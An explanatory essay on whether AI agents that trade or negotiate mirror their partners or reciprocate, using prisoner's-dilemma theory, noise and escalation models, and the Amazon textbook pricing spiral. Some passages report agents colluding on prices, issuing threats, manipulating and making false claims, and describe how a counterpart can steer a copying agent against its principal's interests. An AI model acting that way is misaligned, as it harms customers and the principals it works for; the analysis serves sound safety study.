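# What follows for safety if AI agents mirror their partners instead of reciprocating

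## Mirroring, reciprocity and the risks in question

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf by writing messages, making offers and placing orders. When two agents deal with each other over several rounds, one may answer cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. That agent may be reciprocating, which means returning benefits and harms, or it may only be mirroring, which means repeating whatever its partner last did. The two are easy to confuse because they often produce the same behavior, but they could have quite different consequences for safety.

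### The prisoner's dilemma

Most research on the matter uses a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs, which Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, also put before language models, are these (the row player's points come first):

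| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that any payoffs ranked in this order create the same problem. Mutual cooperation is the best the pair can do if it also earns them at least as much as taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, since taking turns averages 2.5 points each per round.

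A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repetition changes that, as long as the players do not know which round is the last, because each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then repeats the partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Defecting once therefore earns less on average than cooperating whenever the chance of another round is above two in three. Defecting for good earns less than cooperating whenever that chance is above one in two.

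People tend to forget that tit-for-tat never defects first. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a paper on agents that can read each other's strategies, points out that this defines the rule as much as retaliation does.

### One record, two explanations

Mirroring here means repeating the partner's last move, tone or level of force because the partner used it, regardless of its effect on the agent or the partner's intention. In genuine reciprocity, the agent judges the partner's act by its effect and apparent intention, then returns benefit for benefit and harm for harm, using whatever move achieves this, even if it differs from the partner's.

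The part about intention comes from economics. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, describe reciprocity as a response to perceived kindness and unkindness, and argue that people judge kindness by the intention behind an act as well as its consequences. An agent doesn't need feelings to reciprocate in this sense, because "genuine" refers to what the response depends on. A mirroring agent needs only a record of its partner's last move, while a reciprocating agent also needs to know what the move was worth to it and to estimate what the partner was trying to do. A fairly simple program with access to the payoffs and an error log could do this.

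Now take five rounds in which the partner defects once, in round 2, and the agent plays tit-for-tat.

| Round | Partner | Agent | Points (agent, partner) | If the agent mirrors | If the agent reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | No move to copy yet | Opens with a benefit |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0, 5 | Copies round 1 | Returns the benefit of round 1 |
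| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 5, 0 | Copies round 2 | Returns the harm of round 2 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Copies round 3 | Returns the benefit of round 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Copies round 4 | Returns the benefit of round 4 |

Both explanations fit every move. Round 1 is slightly harder to explain as mirroring, because there is no earlier move to copy and the opening has to come from the agent's training or instructions. The opening matters because two mirrors that both start by cooperating will keep cooperating, while two that both start by defecting will keep defecting for 1 point a round, and nothing in the copying itself will get them out.

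Published labels can obscure whether a model is mirroring or reciprocating. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives each model a "reciprocity index", which is how often it cooperated after its partner cooperated minus how often it cooperated after its partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, and the paper classes it as a "strict reciprocator". A program that only copied its partner's last move would score 100, the maximum. The index measures how strongly a model reacts, but it doesn't show what the model is reacting to.

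### Where mirroring and reciprocity part

Mirroring and reciprocity lead to different moves after an accidental defection. Suppose the partner in the table meant to cooperate in round 2, but a software fault sent the wrong move. The mirror still defects in round 3. A reciprocator that can tell the defection was a fault has no unkindness to repay, so it cooperates. Falk and Fischbacher brought intentions into their theory for this kind of case, to explain why people respond differently to the same consequences in different settings. If the partner is also a mirror, it responds to the round 3 defection by defecting in round 4, and the two can go on alternating defections (a retaliation echo).

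However, a reciprocator must be able to distinguish a fault from an attack. If it cannot, it will retaliate exactly as a mirroring agent does, and if it accepts every claim of a fault, it will encourage false claims.

Mirroring and reciprocity also differ when the same move is cooperative for one side but not for the other. Pal and colleagues called the two options L and R, and L was the cooperative choice for both players, so copying the partner's letter was the same as returning the favor. If L were cooperative for one player and R for the other, an agent that copied its partner's L might answer a benefit with a harm. Two mirroring agents that both started on L would stay on L indefinitely, with one collecting 5 points a round and the other 0. In bargaining, for example, a seller that holds its price in a rising market is doing the buyer a favor, but a buyer that copies the seller by holding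 its bid has conceded nothing.

The last case is a partner that acts in order to be copied. It might make a string of trivial concessions to get the agent conceding too, then raise the term that matters. A mirroring agent copies the pattern whatever its purpose, while a reciprocator weighs what each concession was worth and returns small favors with small ones. But a partner that cooperates sincerely for nine rounds and defects in the tenth will catch a reciprocator just as easily. There is some reason to suspect that current models can be steered in this way. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that they respond within a few rounds when a partner switches strategy, although a competent reciprocator would do that too.

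### Why AI agents in particular

Agents that work for different people or firms (their "principals") have started to do business with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an agent buy and sell their belongings on an internal marketplace. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft had their agents negotiate a US Treasury trade, which humans then approved. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes it as a proof of concept. These are small beginnings, but in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect a large agent economy to emerge on the current path. Its agents would transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, so nobody would be in a position to interrupt a bad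 exchange in progress.

Many of these agents are also copies of one another. In the Project Deal run that decided who got what, every agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers call interaction between two copies of the same model or program "self-play". When two people quarrel, the more patient one often ends it. Two copies share the tendencies their training gave them, so if one mirrors, the other probably does too, and neither would be patient enough to end a quarrel.

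Different instructions might make copies behave differently, but the evidence is mixed. Some Project Deal participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, or on prices after accounting for their higher asking prices. In the bare prisoner's dilemma, Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to exploit the other agent as much as possible, and all five models they tested switched to defecting almost always. A friendly office marketplace and a two-option game are both very different from situations such as a contract dispute between two companies' agents, so it is hard to say which result would apply there.

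The way developers train these systems is another reason to suspect mirroring. They first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, and when a transcript shows insults answered with insults, another insult is a likely continuation. This doesn't establish that models mirror, because developers then train them further, which might weaken the tendency or strengthen it. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that training on people's preferences between answers rewards agreement, so that models "mirror beliefs and approval cues" even when that makes them less accurate. They add that when one model's output becomes another's input, the loop can magnify small deviations. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and agreeing with a user's opinions is different from copying a rival's threats.

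### The suspected consequences

If agents do mirror, three things could go wrong.

1. **Spirals of retaliation.** One hostile move, perhaps an accident, sets off a run of hostile replies, and copies of one model would be especially exposed. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst that can happen is endless defection, because there is no move harsher than defecting. Where moves come in degrees, as with threats or military force, there is also the possibility of runaway escalation, in which each reply exceeds the move it answers. Exact copying would hold the level steady, so runaway escalation takes some overshoot on top of mirroring.
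2. **Control by the partner.** Whoever sets the pattern decides how the agent behaves. The agent's principal may believe that it is bargaining for them when in fact it is following the other side's lead.
3. **Cooperation that depends on names.** An agent that cooperates because it copies a familiar word may stop when the same choice appears under another word. A developer could then test it, find it cooperative, and deploy it somewhere its cooperation fails.

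Mirrored cooperation can also harm people outside the game, whose losses the payoff table leaves out. If the players are sellers and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, they are colluding, and their customers pay for the 3 points each seller gains. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classify a proposal between competing agents to fix retail prices as misaligned, along with threats, manipulation and false factual claims. Genuine reciprocity doesn't prevent collusion, because returning favors helps sustain a cartel.

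### What the evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can show exactly how an agent following a given rule behaves when it meets a copy of itself, an accident or a manipulator, but whether any language model follows that rule has to be tested. Simulations can compare simple programs that read intentions with the same programs when they don't. Experiments on people can show whether knowing that a harm was accidental calms them down. Neither the simulations nor the experiments involve language models, so their results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

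Games between language models let researchers study AI agents directly while controlling the partner, the payoffs and the names of the moves, but the results are hard to interpret. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that its agents' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, which fits neither mirroring nor reciprocity well. The paper cautions that the comparison does not identify what causes cooperation. Games in which the researcher changes one thing at a time, such as the names of the moves, are more informative than records of ordinary play. But if adding a single sentence to the prompt can make a model defect every time, results from one prompt may not hold for another.

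Simulated markets and crises are closer to real use because they involve money, messages and actions of varying severity, but this also makes their results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending businesses over a simulated year. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when the email received was misaligned. They present this as an association, not as a causal effect. Even a causal effect would not show the motive, because an agent that lies to a liar could be copying it or retaliating.

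Records of agents outside the laboratory are realistic, but nobody assigned the partners or staged the provocations, and two agents may both turn hostile only because the same event affected them. Testing remedies can also help identify what causes a spiral of hostility. If telling an agent to consider its partner's intentions ends the spiral but a general instruction to be nice does not, this is some evidence that blind copying was driving it, at least for that model in that setting.

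## Theory: how one hostile move travels between two agents that copy

Whether copying leads to a spiral of retaliation can partly be calculated from the rule the agents follow and the chance that a move comes out wrong. The calculation is the same whether the agents are language models or a few lines of code, and it also applies to a reciprocator that cannot tell a mistaken move from an attack.

### Two mirrors and one error

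Suppose two perfect mirrors, A and B, both open by cooperating, with the same payoffs as before. In round 2, a fault turns A's cooperation into a defection.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects (by error) | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

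B copies A's defection in round 3, A copies it back in round 4, and so on. Each agent now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although neither ever intended a hostile move. A second error gets them out of this alternation, although *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the mathematics of cooperation, describes the pair as having no real hope of escape. The second error is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Suppose it occurs in a round when A is due to cooperate and B to defect. If it flips B's move, both cooperate and the retaliation ends. If it flips A's move, both defect and earn 1 point a round until a third error starts the alternation again.

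The long run is easier to see by following a single move. A's move in round 1 becomes B's move in round 2, then A's in round 3, and B's first move makes the same journey from the other side. The whole game is therefore two moves changing hands every round, and an error flips one of them for good (or until another error flips it back). If errors strike each move independently with probability ε, the chance that an agent cooperates in round n is

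½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ

With one error in 100 moves, the cooperation rate is 91% in round 10, 75% in round 34 and 57% in round 100, and it eventually approaches 50%. Since the two traveling moves are independent, all four outcomes in the payoff table become equally common, and each agent averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. A lower error rate only delays this decline. With one error in 1,000 moves, cooperation takes about 346 rounds to fall to 75%, but it still approaches 50%.

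Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. If two tit-for-tat players make any errors at all, over a long enough match they earn what a player tossing a coin would earn. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked this by simulating 500-round matches at different noise levels, and found that the scores of two tit-for-tat players agreed with those of a tit-for-tat player facing a random player.

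Errors also limit how long the opening move matters. Without errors, it determines the whole game between two agents that copy each other, but with errors, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains, play settles into the same long-run distribution whatever the starting state. Training an agent to open kindly therefore improves only the early rounds.

In short interactions, only the early rounds may matter. If two agents negotiate for ten rounds and each errs on 1% of its moves, there is an 82% chance that neither makes an error. The long-run figure applies to agents that deal with each other hundreds of times, such as two firms' purchasing systems.

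### Taking turns makes it worse

So far both agents have moved at once, but agents that exchange messages or offers usually take turns, which changes the effect of a single error. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, points out that two tit-for-tat agents then fall into continuous mutual punishment instead of alternating between cooperation and defection. If A defects by mistake, B copies the defection, A copies B's, and every later move is also a defection. Each agent copies the one move just before its own, so after the error there is no cooperative move left to copy, and none to raise the average.

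Neill scores each pair of consecutive moves as a round of the ordinary game. After an error, the agents then earn 1 point per round instead of 2.5, until a second error restores cooperation. Over the long run they spend half their time cooperating and half defecting, and average barely above 2 points, less than the 2.25 that agents get when they mirror each other simultaneously. This turn-taking model is probably the better one for agents that negotiate by message.

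Some rules handle errors worse than mirroring does. Grim Trigger, for example, cooperates until its partner first defects and then never cooperates again. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) calls it highly susceptible to noise, and a single error between two Grim Triggers would lead both to defect permanently. In Axelrod's second computer tournament, it came 52nd of 62 entries and last among the 39 that never defected first. Both rules can return harm for harm, but mirroring has the advantage of ignoring everything before the last round.

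### Reaction strength and self-persistence

Real agents rarely mirror their partners perfectly, so it helps to measure how close they come. Game theorists describe an agent that remembers only the previous round using four numbers, which are its rates of cooperation after each possible outcome. The rate p(CD) is how often the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The rates p(CC), p(DC) and p(DD) are defined the same way, with the agent's own move listed first. Pal and colleagues obtained these rates from language models by asking each one what it would do after each outcome.

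Two summaries of the four rates matter here. Reaction strength, R, is how much likelier the agent is to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, holding its own last move fixed:

R = ½[p(CC) − p(CD)] + ½[p(DC) − p(DD)]

Self-persistence, P, is the same comparison for the agent's own last move, holding the partner's fixed:

P = ½[p(CC) − p(DC)] + ½[p(CD) − p(DD)]

A perfect mirror has R = 1 and P = 0. An agent that always repeats itself has R = 0 and P = 1.

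Holding the other move fixed is essential. Suppose two agents always repeat their own previous move, and that both start by cooperating in some games and both start by defecting in the others. Each agent then cooperates every time its partner has just cooperated and never when its partner has just defected. The "reciprocity index" would give both agents the maximum score, even though neither reacts to the other.

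Now let two alike agents play each other, and assume that the two influences simply add up, so that the partner's last move matters equally whatever the agent itself did. (This is what "no interaction" between the influences means, and it requires p(CC) + p(DD) = p(CD) + p(DC).) Let x and y be the two agents' chances of cooperating in one round, and let m stand for p(DD), the rate after mutual defection. In the next round:

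next x = m + P·x + R·y

next y = m + P·y + R·x

Adding the two lines shows what happens to the pair's overall level of cooperation, and subtracting them shows what happens to the gap between the agents:

next (x + y) = 2m + (P + R)(x + y)

next (x − y) = (P − R)(x − y)

If something disturbs both agents equally, such as bad news that makes both defect, its effect is multiplied by P + R each round. If it disturbs only one, the resulting difference between them is multiplied by P − R each round. When R is larger than P, that second factor is negative, so the agents swap places every round. For two perfect mirrors the factors are 1 and −1, so neither kind of disturbance shrinks, and the swapping caused by the −1 is the retaliation echo.

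An agent with R = 0.6 and P = 0.35 might have cooperation rates of 97%, 37%, 62% and 2% after the four outcomes. A difference between two such agents shrinks to a quarter of its size in one round and reverses sign, so an observer would hardly see any alternation. A shared disturbance shrinks by only 5% a round and takes between 13 and 14 rounds to halve. The two agents would quickly come to cooperate at similar rates, whether high or low, and those rates would then change slowly. If an agent's own last move weighs more than its partner's, as *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* generally found, there is no alternation, but the pair can still be slow to recover together. Seeing no tit-for-tat is therefore poor evidence that a pair of agents recovers well.

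Execution errors fit into the same scheme. If a fraction ε of moves comes out reversed, both R and P shrink by the factor 1 − 2ε. A mirror with a 1% error rate has R = 0.98, so a disturbance between two of them halves in about 34 rounds. But new errors keep arriving, and they balance recovery at m/(1 − P − R), which here is 0.01/0.02, or 50%, the same even odds as before.

The assumption that the influences are additive can fail badly. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection, but not after the two mixed outcomes. Its R and P are both zero, even though its next move always depends on what its partner did. For such an agent the decay factors are no use, and one has to work through the rounds by hand.

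### Forgiveness, contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Mirroring causes trouble because R is so close to 1, so the obvious remedy is to lower R. Generous tit-for-tat answers cooperation with cooperation but leaves some fraction of defections unanswered. Molander proposed unconditional generosity of this kind, and argued that an agent can be somewhat generous without exposing itself to exploitation. The table shows the consequences for two identical agents with a 1% error rate. The last column ignores errors and shows what a partner would earn by always defecting against such an agent.

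| Defections forgiven | R | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Long-run cooperation | Points per round | A permanent defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 34 | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| One in ten | 0.88 | 5.5 | 92% | 2.91 | 1.40 |
| One in three | 0.65 | 1.6 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 |

Forgiving just one defection in ten produces most of the gain, raising cooperation from 50% to 92%, and it gives a permanent defector very little.

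One defection in three happens to be the most an agent can forgive under these payoffs without giving its partner a reason to defect. A partner that defects once earns 5 points in that round instead of 3, a gain of 2. It then faces a two-in-three chance of retaliation, and if it has gone back to cooperating, it loses 3 points when retaliation comes. The expected loss is also 2, so the defection gains it nothing. If the agent forgave more often, the partner would gain from an occasional defection. The limit is lower if the relationship may end. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, the agent can forgive only about one defection in four.

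The drawback of generosity is that the agent must commit to it without knowing why its partner defected. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) object that fixed forgiveness averages over the possible causes of a defection and cannot adapt to the particular partner. They propose an agent that infers what its partner intended. A generous mirror forgives an attacker and a partner with a faulty connection at the same one-in-three rate, which is too often for the attacker and too rarely for the partner with the faulty connection.

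Under a cruder rule, tit-for-two-tats, an agent defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, so a single error starts no echo. But a partner that notices this can defect every second round, alternately scoring 5 and 3 for an average of 4, while the forgiving agent averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat prevents this by forgiving at random, so the partner can't know which defection will go unpunished.

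An agent playing contrite tit-for-tat retaliates when its partner defects, unless the partner is retaliating for a defection the agent made by mistake. In the example above, A defects by error in round 2 and B retaliates in round 3. A would ordinarily defect in return in round 4, but a contrite A cooperates. B also cooperates in round 4, copying A's move from round 3, so the retaliation ends. Each agent averages 2.5 points over rounds 2 and 3 and loses nothing after that. A permanent defector can exploit a contrite agent only in the first round, because the agent has no errors of its own to make up for.

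However, contrition works only if the agent knows that its own move went wrong, for example because its log records a delivery failure. It doesn't help when the partner misreads a move. If A cooperates and B mistakes the move for a defection, B defects in the next round, believing that it is retaliating. A sees an unprovoked attack and has nothing to be contrite about, so it defects in turn, and the echo starts just as it would between two plain mirrors. Misreadings may well be the more common kind of error among agents that communicate in natural language, where a curt message can look like a threat.

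A rule that Axelrod discusses under the name Moderate Envy gets much the same result with less knowledge. It defects whenever the partner has defected more often than the agent has. After A defects by mistake, B defects once, which makes their counts equal, and both go back to cooperating. Neither agent needs to know that the first defection was an accident, because the rule only requires them to count defections. But their counts must agree, so this rule also fails when an agent misreads a move.

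Under win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, an agent bases its next move on its own last payoff, not directly on the partner's move. If the payoff was high (5 or 3), the agent repeats its move, and if it was low (1 or 0), the agent switches. After A defects by mistake, A has received 5 and keeps defecting, while B has received 0 and switches to defection. Both defect in round 3, receive 1 each, and switch to cooperation in round 4. *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) proposed the rule partly because tit-for-tat does poorly against a copy of itself when there is noise.

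Pavlov's weakness is that it keeps returning to cooperation with a partner that never cooperates. Against a permanent defector, it alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0, and defecting, which earns it 1. The defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is what it would have earned by cooperating. Mahadew and Shock saw learning agents find this cycle. The agents' scores against Pavlov stayed high while mutual cooperation collapsed at any noise level above zero.

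Pavlov also depends on simultaneous moves. Neill shows that when two Pavlov players take turns, an error sets off a repeating six-turn cycle of exploitation and punishment. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when players take turns and sometimes make errors, every stable cooperative rule with a one-round memory has to randomize, cooperating with a specific probability after mutual defection. So Pavlov may fail between agents that take turns sending messages, even though it works in the standard laboratory game, and random forgiveness is the safer choice.

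Axelrod reports that he and Jianzhong Wu compared these rules directly in a noisy version of his second tournament, using the original entries. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both did well, but Pavlov did not. A rule's success depends on the other entries, though, and these dated from the early 1980s.

A mirroring agent could adopt generosity without understanding anything. If it copies its partner's last move but occasionally skips a defection, it is still only copying, just less faithfully. Contrition is closer to reciprocity, since the agent has to distinguish what it meant to do from what it did. Generosity can therefore give a mirroring agent a good part of the protection that people might hope to get from genuine reciprocity.

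### When moves come in degrees

In the prisoner's dilemma, P + R can never exceed 1 for agents whose influences are additive, because no agent can cooperate more than 100% of the time after mutual cooperation. So a disturbance may last forever, but it can't grow. Prices, threats and military force have no such limit, or at least none that the agents reach soon.

Suppose agent A answers each hostile act with an act *a* times as severe, and agent B answers with an act *b* times as severe. If B starts with an act of severity 1, A replies with severity *a*, B with *ab*, and A with *a*²*b*. Each full exchange multiplies the severity by *ab*, so the conflict grows without limit if *ab* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. One side can overreact without runaway escalation if the other underreacts enough to compensate. For example, if A returns 1.25 times the severity it receives, B can keep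 the severity steady from one exchange to the next by returning 0.8 times.

Two perfect mirrors have a = b = 1, which puts them exactly at the border, so even a very small bias determines whether severity grows or shrinks. If both agents intend to match their partner's severity but perceive it as 10% worse than it was, each exchange multiplies the severity by 1.21. It doubles in under four exchanges and is nearly seven times its original level after ten. Experimenters have looked for this kind of bias in people trading pushes of measured force.

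Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described arms races between two states with a pair of equations of this sort. If x and y are the two sides' levels of armament, then

rate of change of x = k·y − α·x + g

rate of change of y = l·x − β·y + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g and h are standing grievances that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbor. Richardson's race settles down if αβ is greater than kl and runs away if it is smaller. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that ab must be below 1 for stability. If B held its arms fixed, A would eventually settle at k/α times B's level (plus a constant for its grievance), so k/α corresponds to a and l/β to b.

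Grievance terms raise hostility above the level that simple multiplication predicts. If two identical sides each return 90% of the other's last move and add 1 unit for a grievance, they settle at 10 units. If they return 99%, they settle at 100. If they are perfect mirrors, they never settle, because each reply is 1 unit higher than the last. This growth is steady, whereas it would be explosive if each side returned more than it received. Perfect mirrors are therefore safe from runaway escalation only if nothing is pushing their hostility upward.

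### Two pricing programs on Amazon

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a case of copying with almost no other causes involved. In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy an out-of-print textbook, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen followed the two prices every day. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The product of the two multipliers is 1.268, so each daily exchange raised both prices by nearly 27%, and they doubled about every three days.

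The recorded prices are consistent with these multipliers. Early in his watch, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy priced at $3,536,675.57. Eight more exchanges would bring it to within about $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak he recorded on April 18. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed it down to $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) attributes the end of the spiral to profnath noticing. If the spiral had begun near these lower prices, it would have taken about seven weeks of daily updates to reach the peak, with neither seller intervening.

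Neither program was hostile, and each makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook was relying on its better customer ratings and did not have the book, so it had to charge enough to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. He describes the cause as the theory does, as two sellers multiplying each other's prices by factors whose product was greater than 1. He adds that neither program had a built-in check on its prices.

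Profnath's program set its price at 99.83% of bordeebook's, which was too close to stop the spiral. To do that, it would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21% every day. An agent that copies faithfully reproduces all of its partner's overshoot, so it can help sustain an escalation, even though people may think it harmless because it never goes further than its partner.

The case illustrates the mechanism clearly but is not evidence of how common it is. Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only such case, which is plausible but a guess. The programs were far simpler than a language model, which might detect that a textbook should not cost a million dollars. Whether it would act on that depends on the model and its instructions.

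### What is special about copies

Some spirals become impossible when both agents are copies of one model. Suppose the copies are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and they move simultaneously with the same instructions and payoffs. In the first round they face identical situations and make the same move. Their histories are then identical too, so they make the same move in every later round. They can cooperate forever, defect forever, or switch between the two together, but one can never defect while the other cooperates, so a retaliation echo can't start.

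In practice, copies of the same model can easily act differently. Language models usually choose each word at random from the probabilities they compute, so two copies given the same text can answer differently. One copy may be buying and the other selling, or they may have different principals with different instructions. *Payoff scaling* paired each model only with itself, but told some copies that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish. A fault that affects only one copy's message has the same effect. Once the copies have made different moves, being copies does not make their moves match again, and if they are mirrors, they alternate like any other pair of mirrors.

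Copies share exposure to the same disturbances. Both may misread the same ambiguous notice or run into the same bug after an update. For simultaneous mirrors, a shared error is worse than one that affects a single agent. A shared error takes them from cooperation to mutual defection at 1 point a round, while a single agent's error would leave them alternating at 2.5. If every error struck both copies at once, they would spend half of the long run cooperating and half defecting, for an average of 2 points instead of 2.25. The difference is modest, but tests that introduce errors one agent at a time will understate the points lost.

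A larger problem is that copies cannot make up for each other's faults. When a perfect mirror is paired with an agent that forgives one defection in three, again with a 1% error rate, both cooperate about 95% of the time, which is nearly as good as when both partners forgive. Two copies can't be paired this way, because either both forgive or neither does. Nor can one copy offset the other's overreaction. When a and b are equal, escalation runs away if a exceeds 1, and each exchange applies the excess twice. Two copies of bordeebook's program would have raised the price by 61% in each exchange, while two copies of profnath's would have lowered it by about a third of a percent.

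Whether two agents share a flaw matters more here than how bad the flaw is. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that when players take turns, neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay lose-shift can correct an error against its own copy. A pair with one of each can. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the win-stay lose-shift player defects in response, and tit-for-tat copies that defection. The win-stay lose-shift player, now earning the low payoff for mutual defection, switches to cooperation, and tit-for-tat copies that too.

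## Theory: what a partner can make a copying agent do

After its first move, a perfect mirror makes no choices of its own, so a partner that knows it is facing one can plan the mirror's moves in advance. In many games, though, the copying also keeps the partner from gaining at the mirror's expense for long. To exploit the mirror a second time, the partner first has to get it cooperating again, which it can only do by cooperating while the mirror is still defecting.

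### Why nobody gets far ahead of a mirror

In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2018) proved a limit on how far a tit-for-tat player can fall behind. They call tit-for-tat "essentially unbeatable" in a game if no opponent can lead it by more than the largest gap that a single round can produce. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, that gap is 5 points, so a partner can never be more than 5 points ahead, however many rounds they play. The proof holds even against an opponent who knows the rule and its opening move, plans infinitely far ahead and never makes a mistake.

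The idea of the proof is simple bookkeeping. Give each defection a value of 5 and each cooperation a value of 0. The partner's lead in any round is then the value of its own move minus the value of the mirror's move, which comes to 5 if only the partner defects, −5 if only the mirror does, and 0 if their moves match. But the mirror's move is the partner's own move from the round before. Each of the partner's moves therefore counts once in its favor and, a round later, once against it. Over the whole game everything cancels except the two ends:

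partner's total lead = value of its latest move − value of the mirror's first move

Suppose the mirror opens by cooperating and the partner defects, defects, cooperates, defects and cooperates. The partner's lead over the mirror changes by +5, 0, −5, +5 and −5, which adds up to zero. The largest lead the partner can finish with is 5 points, which it gets by defecting in the last round.

The cancellation works in any game where each move has a fixed value of this kind, whatever the other side plays. Duersch and colleagues show that among symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same moves and payoffs, tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in exactly those where such values exist. Economists call these exact potential games. They include every symmetric game with two moves, as well as common textbook models of two firms setting output or prices. Another example is two firms funding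 a tool that benefits them equally. The firm that paid less is ahead by the difference, so a firm that always matches its partner's previous contribution can't fall behind by more than the largest single contribution.

More sophisticated agents can do worse than agents that copy. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) briefly describes the experiment that started this research. People played a market game against computers running various learning rules, and on average they easily beat every program except one, which copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round. A stubborn opponent can exploit a program that predicts its opponent's output and chooses the best reply. If the opponent keeps its output high, the program eventually cuts its own, and the gap between their total earnings grows every round.

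However, a player can be hard to beat and still do badly. Against a partner that always defects, a mirror never falls more than 5 points behind, but it earns only 99 points in 100 rounds, compared with 300 under mutual cooperation. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that does well across diverse settings.

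### Equal scores, at a level the partner chooses

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of rules they call zero-determinant strategies. A player using one can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. For example, it can ensure that its own average exceeds 1 point (the score for mutual defection) by three times as much as its partner's does. One rule that achieves this cooperates 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after only it cooperated, 27% after only it defected, and never after mutual defection. The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.91 points a round while the extortionate player gets 3.73.

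Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, showed that it forces equal average scores in exactly the symmetric games where it is essentially unbeatable. In those games, neither player's lead ever exceeds one round's payoff gap, so the average lead per round approaches zero over a long game. Tit-for-tat therefore "can also never win", as Ueda puts it.

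A mirror is therefore safe from extortion, but it scores poorly against an extortionate player. Under the extortionate rule above, the two averages must be equal, and the extortionate player's surplus over 1 point must be three times the mirror's. Both conditions hold only if each player averages 1 point, so the pair ends up in permanent defection. An agent that simply cooperated would have averaged 1.91 points.

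The partner can't avoid this by remembering more rounds. Press and Dyson proved that against a player that remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gets the same result as some strategy that also remembers only one round.

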